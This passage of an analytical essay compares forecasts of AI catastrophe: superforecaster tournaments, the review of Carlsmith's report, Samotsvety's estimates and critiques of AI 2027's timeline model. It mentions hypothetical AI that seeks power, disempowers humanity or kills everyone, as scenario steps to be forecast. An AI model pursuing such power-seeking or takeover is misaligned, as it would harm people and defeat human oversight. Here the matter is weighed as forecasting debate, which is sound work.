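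Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his podcast *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), defended the question. He conceded that if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either refuse to give a probability or say something like 0.1%, and he thinks their policy views often follow from that. His main example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and the policy writer Dean Ball. Tegmark's p(doom) was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and Shapira attributed most of their disagreement about what governments should do to this gap.

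The gap between them is much too large for differences in definition to explain easily. In odds, 90% is 81 times as high as 10%, but about 9,000 times as high as 0.1%. Shapira's question is therefore useful for finding out whether two people disagree a little or completely. It is less clear that people's estimates determine which policies they support, since people who dislike regulation may also be quicker to dismiss the danger. Whether governments should rely on such numbers is a separate dispute.

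The numbers also don't show why Tegmark and Ball disagree so widely. The two could argue about a more specific claim, such as whether a trillion-dollar AI disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith originally gave that a 40% chance. Someone who accepted his other five figures would have to put it below 1% to get an answer under 0.1%.

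## Superforecasters give low odds of AI catastrophe, and the communities respond, 2022–2026

In July 2023, people who had been quoting superforecasters on wars and elections learned that superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. At the time, many people worried about AI had in mind something like Ord's 10% or Carlsmith's 5%. Most of the rationalists and effective altruists who wrote about the result argued that superforecasters deserved less trust on this question than on others, rather than lowering their own estimates.

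### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The estimate came from a tournament that Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or general existential risk to answer 59 questions. Readers of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that the experts were an unusual group. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

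Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone argued and forecast again. People typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

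Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to award prizes for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. The closer those predictions were, the more they earned. The method assumes that careful thought brings people nearer to the truth, so the best way to predict what other careful people will forecast is to think carefully about the question.

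The extinction question covered any outcome in which AI reduced the world's population below 5,000. AI experts' median forecast for this by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, Rose Hadshar and the institute list medians of 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but much less likely to cause extinction. Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion.

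A 0.38% risk of extinction is still alarming, because with eight billion people alive it amounts to an expected loss of about 30 million lives. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' estimate would have to stop expecting to die from AI, but could still see reason to fund AI safety.

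### The review of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report by Carlsmith, one of its own researchers. The Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over when FTX collapsed. The reviewers first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith compares their medians with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

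| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable, planning AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
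| **Stated overall probability** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. But they were much more optimistic about the remaining steps. If the first three come true, their figures give a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe, compared with 25% on Carlsmith's.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, although their median for the whole chain was 1%. The median of everyone's overall estimates can be well above the product of the medians if, for example, the same people give high numbers at every step. The last step asks whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which is partly a moral question, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that. Replacing their median of 40% for this step with his 95%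 raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%, so ethics accounts for little of the disagreement.

### Did superforecasters know too little about AI?

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who expected much faster AI progress than most of the others, wrote that many of them suspected the latest advances were the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One person thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, and McCluskey made some headway by pointing him to existing research. But McCluskey thought the discussions were spread too thinly across the tournament's 59 questions. Another participant recalled a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. That participant also estimated that only a third of the team had joined in the discussion.

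One participant also complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. A biology expert admitted to going along with everyone else's numbers on the AI questions. These accounts are a good reason to doubt that every forecast reflected months of study, but they don't show that better-informed superforecasters would have given higher odds.

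The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 between eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

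The sceptics' estimates moved by only 0.02 percentage points after 80 hours, which suggests that they weren't low only because the sceptics hadn't heard the arguments. However, the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be especially hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned. This could be because learning about safety makes people more concerned, or because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

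The review of Carlsmith's report is further evidence against this explanation. Its superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to the steps that depend most on technical knowledge, including how hard AI will be to align, but they doubted that AI could do enormous damage and then defeat everyone who tried to stop it. As an EA Forum commenter argued about the tournament, this is partly a question of geopolitics, and software experts have no special knowledge of how governments and armies would respond.

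### Were they only predicting each other?

Another reply is that reciprocal scoring rewarded people for guessing the consensus. This worry is reasonable, because if everybody expects superforecasters to be sceptical, predicting low numbers earns a good score whether or not the numbers are right. Superforecasters did score better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

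Both groups had the incentive, so it does not explain why they disagreed. It also applied to people's predictions of others' forecasts, not directly to their own. If the wish to match other people affected the results, it may have raised the superforecasters' estimates. The background material listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant who put the risk at 22% thought many people had treated the estimates by Ord and Carlsmith as the pessimistic extreme and had not wanted to go higher.

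The forecasters who best predicted others' estimates gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%. A good reciprocal score shows that someone knows what other forecasters think, not necessarily that their own estimates are reliable. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that reciprocal scoring would be valuable even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. That is a sensible reason to use it, but only modest support for using it in a tournament about 2100.

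*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. They also made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The same could be true of the sceptics.

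### The tested range

The most convincing reply is that superforecasters have not been shown to be good at this kind of question. GJP's questions closed within two years, and its organisers mostly avoided asking about very unlikely events. The institute itself warned that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods, and that there was little evidence of their accuracy on technical subjects such as AI.

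People may also be unable to express such small probabilities reliably. The institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction in two formats. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages and saw everyday examples, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. The second figure is 750,000 times smaller. An institute employee expected superforecasters to be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested how much less. Even an effect a thousandth as large would be enough to raise 0.38% to about the experts' 3%, or lower it to 1 in 200,000.

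This objection applies equally to everyone else, including Ord, Carlsmith and the tournament's AI experts, none of whom has a record of forecasting extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses the wide spread of the tournament's answers to argue that such figures should not guide policy. Someone who sets aside the superforecasters' 0.38% because it is untested has no better reason to keep her own 10%. She has to rely on her arguments, and she can't consistently cite a forecaster's good record when that forecaster agrees with her.

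One commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, and Peter Wildeford, who has done well in Alexander's contests, both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter conceded that the sample was tiny and might have stood out because of confirmation bias. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, another reader suggested that Samotsvety might deserve more trust because its members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology, but called both reasons guesses. The commenters may be right, but a track record is much less useful if people decide whose record matters after seeing the forecasts.

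### How far should other people move?

If the superforecasters' figure is any evidence, it should lower the estimates of people who started out higher. If someone who puts the risk at 10% averages her log odds with theirs, giving theirs a tenth of the weight, her estimate falls to about 7%. With equal weights, it falls to 2%. It stays at 10% only if she gives them no weight or has already accounted for their disagreement.

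Carlsmith said he had already allowed for some of the disagreement, because he knew many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. The reviewers' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' bare numbers on long-range questions. But he lowered his estimate somewhat, reasoning that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower numbers had to make him less so.

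Imagining a higher estimate is a good test of whether someone is being selective. If superforecasters had put the risk at 30%, people worried about AI would almost certainly have quoted them, probably without much discussion of the range in which their forecasting had been tested. By Carlsmith's reasoning, those people should have moved their own estimates at least a little towards the superforecasters' 0.38%.

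Scott Alexander, who had written the admiring review of *Superforecasting*, joked that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat". As a compromise, he considered acting on the outside view while keeping his own estimate, so that other people would not count the experts' opinion twice. He also admitted that he found it harder to take the superforecasters seriously after hearing their arguments, which were the same ones he dismissed when other people made them.

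A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study drew the opposite conclusion. The reader thought that when a long argument fails to move clever people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence the argument isn't good enough. The reader added that the two sides have different temptations, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

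In 2026, a commenter replying to the institute's chief executive on the EA Forum called the tournament's 1% chance of AI extinction "ludicrous" and wrote that nobody should base decisions on it. The 1% was actually the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes, and their figure for AI was lower. The commenter wrote that superforecasters had got this answer wrong even if their procedures were reasonable, and worried that the institute's advice to AI companies had made the companies' safety policies worse.

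This may turn out to be correct, but it means judging the forecasters by whether they agree with the commenter. By that standard, no superforecaster could ever provide evidence that the risk is low. Carlsmith's response was more consistent, and so was Open Philanthropy's decision to pay for a review that might contradict its own researcher. One reader complained that such an outside check on effective altruism's biggest priority should be getting more attention. On the whole, the communities took superforecasters as a reason to state probabilities, but were much less inclined to adopt the superforecasters' own.

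### The first results

Some of the tournament's forecasts soon looked too cautious. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that the forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was already wrong. Superforecasters had expected $35 million and experts $65 million, while outside estimates of the cost of training GPT-4, released in March 2023, were around $60 million.

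By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately, had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
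| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On each test, the experts gave the actual result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because much the same advance in language models produced all of them. Together they therefore favour the experts by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that they would give if they were independent.

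Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts seem to have expected more from new technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

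Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute found no meaningful correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range estimates, though it had hoped that accuracy would show whose estimates to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate quarter, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

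### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. By November 2026, AI had already helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

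In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported from the panel's early results that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), an EA Forum post, pointed out that the survey had actually asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose it would answer 23%, even if they saw almost no chance of a majority doing so.

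Superforecasters have since caught up with the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the panel's fourth wave, experts tended to predict more progress wherever the two groups differed. By the eighth wave, published in June 2026, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had over nine months. The institute reports that both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In 2023, Good Judgment's reviewers had given 40% by 2070, though in answer to a differently worded question.

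Even the new forecasts were soon out of date. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could, 80% of the time, complete software tasks of three hours and six minutes, close to the three and a half hours that both groups expected by the end of the year.

The ninth wave covered catastrophe again and kept the tournament's threshold, the death of 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The tournament's AI experts had said 12% without assuming rapid progress. Experts therefore seem no more worried than in 2022, despite four years of surprises, but the two panels contain different people. Estimates of expert opinion depend heavily on who recruits the experts, and the tournament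 had recruited many from effective altruism.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report had likewise taken many of the dangers seriously but doubted that they would end in human disempowerment.

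The newest wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered AI's benefits instead of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Under the same condition, the median expert in the previous wave gave catastrophe a 10% chance.

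### What faster progress means for extinction

The institute's chief executive wrote in 2026 that most forecasters seemed to be substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities, and that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on the subject had been underwhelming. Their extinction estimates should probably rise, since AI that arrives sooner has more time to cause a disaster before 2100. How much they should rise depends on how much the low estimates relied on AI arriving late.

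A survey at the end of the tournament suggests that different expectations about when AGI will arrive account for only a small part of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. Superforecasters who took part in the survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and AI experts had put it at 2%, about nine times as high. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the figures rose to 1% and 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

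In the follow-up study, sceptics and worried experts both thought AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. They disagreed about what such AI would do and how quickly. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to some very bad outcome over the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery.

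The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. Being wrong about benchmarks should make them less confident of that view about AI, and perhaps move their 2450 forecast much earlier. It has much less bearing on whether AI would want to kill people or could reach every remote village, which were among their main reasons for doubting extinction. The two groups spent weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

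## Forecasting records as credentials for AI scenarios, 2022–2026

Commenters answered the superforecasters' 0.38% by citing a higher figure from Samotsvety, a team whose credibility also rested on its forecasting record. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site later renamed INFER. They won its 2020 and 2021 seasons and recruited other people with strong records.

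Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives the team's relative score for 2021 as −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up (lower is better). Two average Brier scores can't differ by more than 2, so these must be totals over many questions, and a team could widen its lead by answering more of them. Members also did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, where the twelve who list scores had Brier scores 18% to 37% lower than the median. Scott Alexander wrote that if tournaments are for finding out whom to trust, "the science has spoken", and Samotsvety put the line on its home page.

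### From tournament questions to AI takeover

In 2022 the FTX Foundation asked the team for forecasts about AGI, and Lifland polled eleven members. He dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

Although Samotsvety had chosen its members for their accuracy, their individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a roughly 350-fold difference in odds. The five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining gave a combined 14%. Lifland acknowledged that finding some members through social connections had tilted the team towards EA. The comments on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* include a request that readers not overestimate the precision of the figures.

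Lifland, Samotsvety's most successful forecaster, also ranked the forecasts he would defer to on AI risk, and he gave time spent on the subject more weight than a tournament record. He ranked individuals with great judgment who had spent a long time on AI risk, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, above Samotsvety, and Samotsvety above superforecasters.

In January 2023, at Epoch AI's request, eight members of Samotsvety forecast when AGI would arrive. On average they gave it a 31% chance by 2030, and their median dates averaged 2041. Samotsvety (2023) warned that its record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within twelve months. A few months earlier, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given AGI about a 1% chance by 2030, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The groups defined AGI differently,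 but the difference is probably too small to explain such a wide gap. Readers can't use short-range records to choose between the two groups, especially as several Samotsvety members are superforecasters themselves.

### Sempere's doubts

Sempere thought something was going wrong when people treated extinction from AI as nearly certain. His main worry, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, was about which arguments people hear. A small, clever community has spent years building the case that AGI is dangerous, and no comparable group has spent years on the case against. People whose first reaction is that the danger is nonsense usually go and do something else. Those who remain find that they can answer every objection they meet. One of Sempere's teammates compared them to Christian apologists, who can often do the same, but added that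 this does not show the view to be false.

He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts. Much of the early work on AI risk was about systems quite unlike today's neural networks, and he was unsure which of its conclusions still applied. He accepted that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but thought this was little help in predicting the next few decades, when the dangers might first appear in milder forms. His other complaint was that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI. He suspected that isolating people from their normal lives makes them easier to persuade of anything, true or false.

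Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10% and thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were "probably just incorrect". He admitted that parts of his essay might be rationalising a gut feeling. His argument about selection is still good, and it applies to Samotsvety too, since members who found AI interesting may have been more likely to join its AI forecasts.

### How AI 2027 introduced its authors

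*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the best-known use of forecasting records to introduce claims about AI. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other people slow AI development in time to prevent this. The opening lists trend extrapolations, war games and "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the story. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks.

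Those successes were of two kinds, and Lifland's came from tournaments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander calls him a superforecaster ranked first on RAND's forecasting initiative, formerly INFER. Samotsvety's page marks the members who hold Good Judgment's official superforecaster title, and Lifland is not among them, so Alexander was using the term in its looser sense. The ranking is real, but it is based on the kind of short-range questions that Samotsvety had warned about.

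Daniel Kokotajlo's success was *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's near future that he published in August 2021, two years after his digest of GJP's methods. Before ChatGPT existed, it anticipated models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. It predicted some advances too late. Kokotajlo expected AI to reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but by late 2022 a system from Meta already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. Alexander thought a reader who missed the date could mistake the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

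This is much more relevant to AI than a high rank on INFER, because it concerned the right subject and looked several years ahead. But a story without probabilities can't be scored like a tournament forecast, and readers tend to remember what it got right. Alexander was also judging his own co-author.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The scenario came with a mathematical model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than a person. One version of the model started from the research group METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecasters estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months and guessed how long it would have to be before an AI qualified as a superhuman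 coder. Lifland chose a horizon of ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.

They gave roughly 40% of the probability to steady doubling and another 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A pseudonymous computational physicist called titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what that second assumption implies. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

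t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, t never reaches 45 months. Solving for n gives the time horizon after t months:

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. After 22.5 months the horizon is about 24 hours, after 36 months it is about five working years, and at 45 months it is infinite.

The curve therefore guarantees a superhuman coder by 2029, however hard anyone believes the job is. Jurkovic's requirement of six weeks is about ten doublings away, which takes 45 months if the doubling time stays constant and 29 if it shrinks, as on the superexponential curve. Lifland's requirement of ten years is about sixteen doublings away, which takes 73 months at a constant doubling time and 37 at a shrinking one. His requirement is about eighty times as demanding, but it adds only eight months on the superexponential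 curve. When one Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

As titotal accepted, a formula that eventually breaks can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but the forecasters needed a good reason to choose this one. They argued that going from week-long to year-long projects takes fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. METR's data did show faster doubling in 2024 and 2025, but that could have been a one-off gain. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite task length and the other only a few months.

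### What the authors conceded

The forecasters preferred a more elaborate version of the model, which first estimated when AI would match the best human on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal read the code and found that it did not include the curve. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates by hand. The model also had not produced a graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction.

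Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland defended adjusting the numbers by intuition, since nobody has data on much of what matters, and thought a flawed public model was better than an unexplained opinion. He had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer about the guesswork, partly because he feared it would lead people outside the rationalist community to dismiss a forecast he thought informative.

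*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes insists too much on matching past data. A LessWrong commenter was less satisfied with the defence. He had always put some weight on the intuitions of smart people with good records on AI, but considered these a completely different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation of trends.

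I think the commenter was right. If the parameters are judgments, the date is only as trustworthy as the people who made those judgments, and the equations support it less than they appear to.

By mid-2026 the team had moved away from relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in the old method, including strong disagreement over superexponential growth. The preferred replacement uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed to automate coding at 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

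This formula never reaches infinity, but it depends heavily on the starting figure. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44 months. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

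### The scenario against events

The team has graded its own predictions twice. The table draws on AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the mid-2026 update.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
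| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Not yet due |

In early 2026 the authors estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In a later update they estimated 70–90%, but they had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They thought their section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well. Their largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. A commenter suggested leaving public attention out when estimating dates, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people hear about it.

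This is a good result for a story written before the events, but it is a limited test because many of the predictions extended trends that were already visible. The predictions that would distinguish this scenario from ordinary rapid progress are that AI will automate its own development and become superintelligent within months, and these are all set in 2027.

### Dates that moved later, then sooner

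The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo's was about 2027 when the writing started, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and had moved to 2028 by mid-2025, largely because of the timelines model.

Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone, was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for the apocalypse. The newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* pointed out. The authors conceded that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

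By April both men had moved their forecasts earlier again, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to faster growth in time horizons and to the quality of new coding models. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, which means his revision came partly from reinterpreting the measurements.

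Other forecasters moved in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who had published at least two dated forecasts. During 2025, Peter Wildeford, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. The writer, who was one of them, thought they could guess the direction of the next revision and took that as a sign that the current forecast was already out of date.

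In November a METR report set off another round. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Many people remained sceptical. Later that month, Kokotajlo debated the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50%, and Erdil at about 20%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

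Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. This will make the forecasts harder to score, because missed dates will not count against them if governments slow development.

### Care, near-term forecasts and takeover

A forecasting record might justify trusting a person's care, their near-term forecasts about AI, or their claims about AI takeover. The evidence for care is good, though most of it comes from how these people behaved after making mistakes. When a Samotsvety member gave an 81% probability to a US Supreme Court outcome that did not happen, he published a post-mortem instead of blaming bad luck, and it is still on Samotsvety's site. The AI 2027 team released its code, rewarded its harshest critic and published its misses. The team's misleading graph and unused curve are reasons to check its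 work, but titotal could find those faults because the material was public.

The 2021 story and the graded predictions, which were about AI, also give some reason to trust Kokotajlo and Lifland on the next year or two of AI progress. Lifland's rank on INFER adds little, since superforecasters also had excellent rankings and badly underestimated the same progress. The sample is small, however, and a single surge in language models accounts for many of the successes.

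Lifland is first on INFER's all-time leaderboard and Sempere is second. Lifland has put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 35%, and Sempere has put the chance of doom at about 10%. Neither man's record shows how well he can predict what AI would do once it surpassed people, and tournament rankings don't help settle the question.

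## The charge of borrowed authority, 2023–2026

If forecasting records can't show whether Lifland's 35% or Sempere's 10% is closer to the truth, governments have little reason to act on either. Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that case in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that writing guesses about extinction as percentages makes them seem more credible, and that governments should not restrict AI development based on such guesses.

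Critics of these numbers often treat three complaints as one. Some say a probability of extinction is meaningless because nothing like it has ever happened. Some accept that it means something but consider it too unreliable to use. Others object that people present it as more reliable than it is. A forecaster's rough guess about next month's weather is unreliable, but it has a clear meaning, and it misleads nobody if she says it is rough. Narayanan and Kapoor complain about reliability and presentation, but they don't think the numbers are meaningless.

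### How to convince a sceptic

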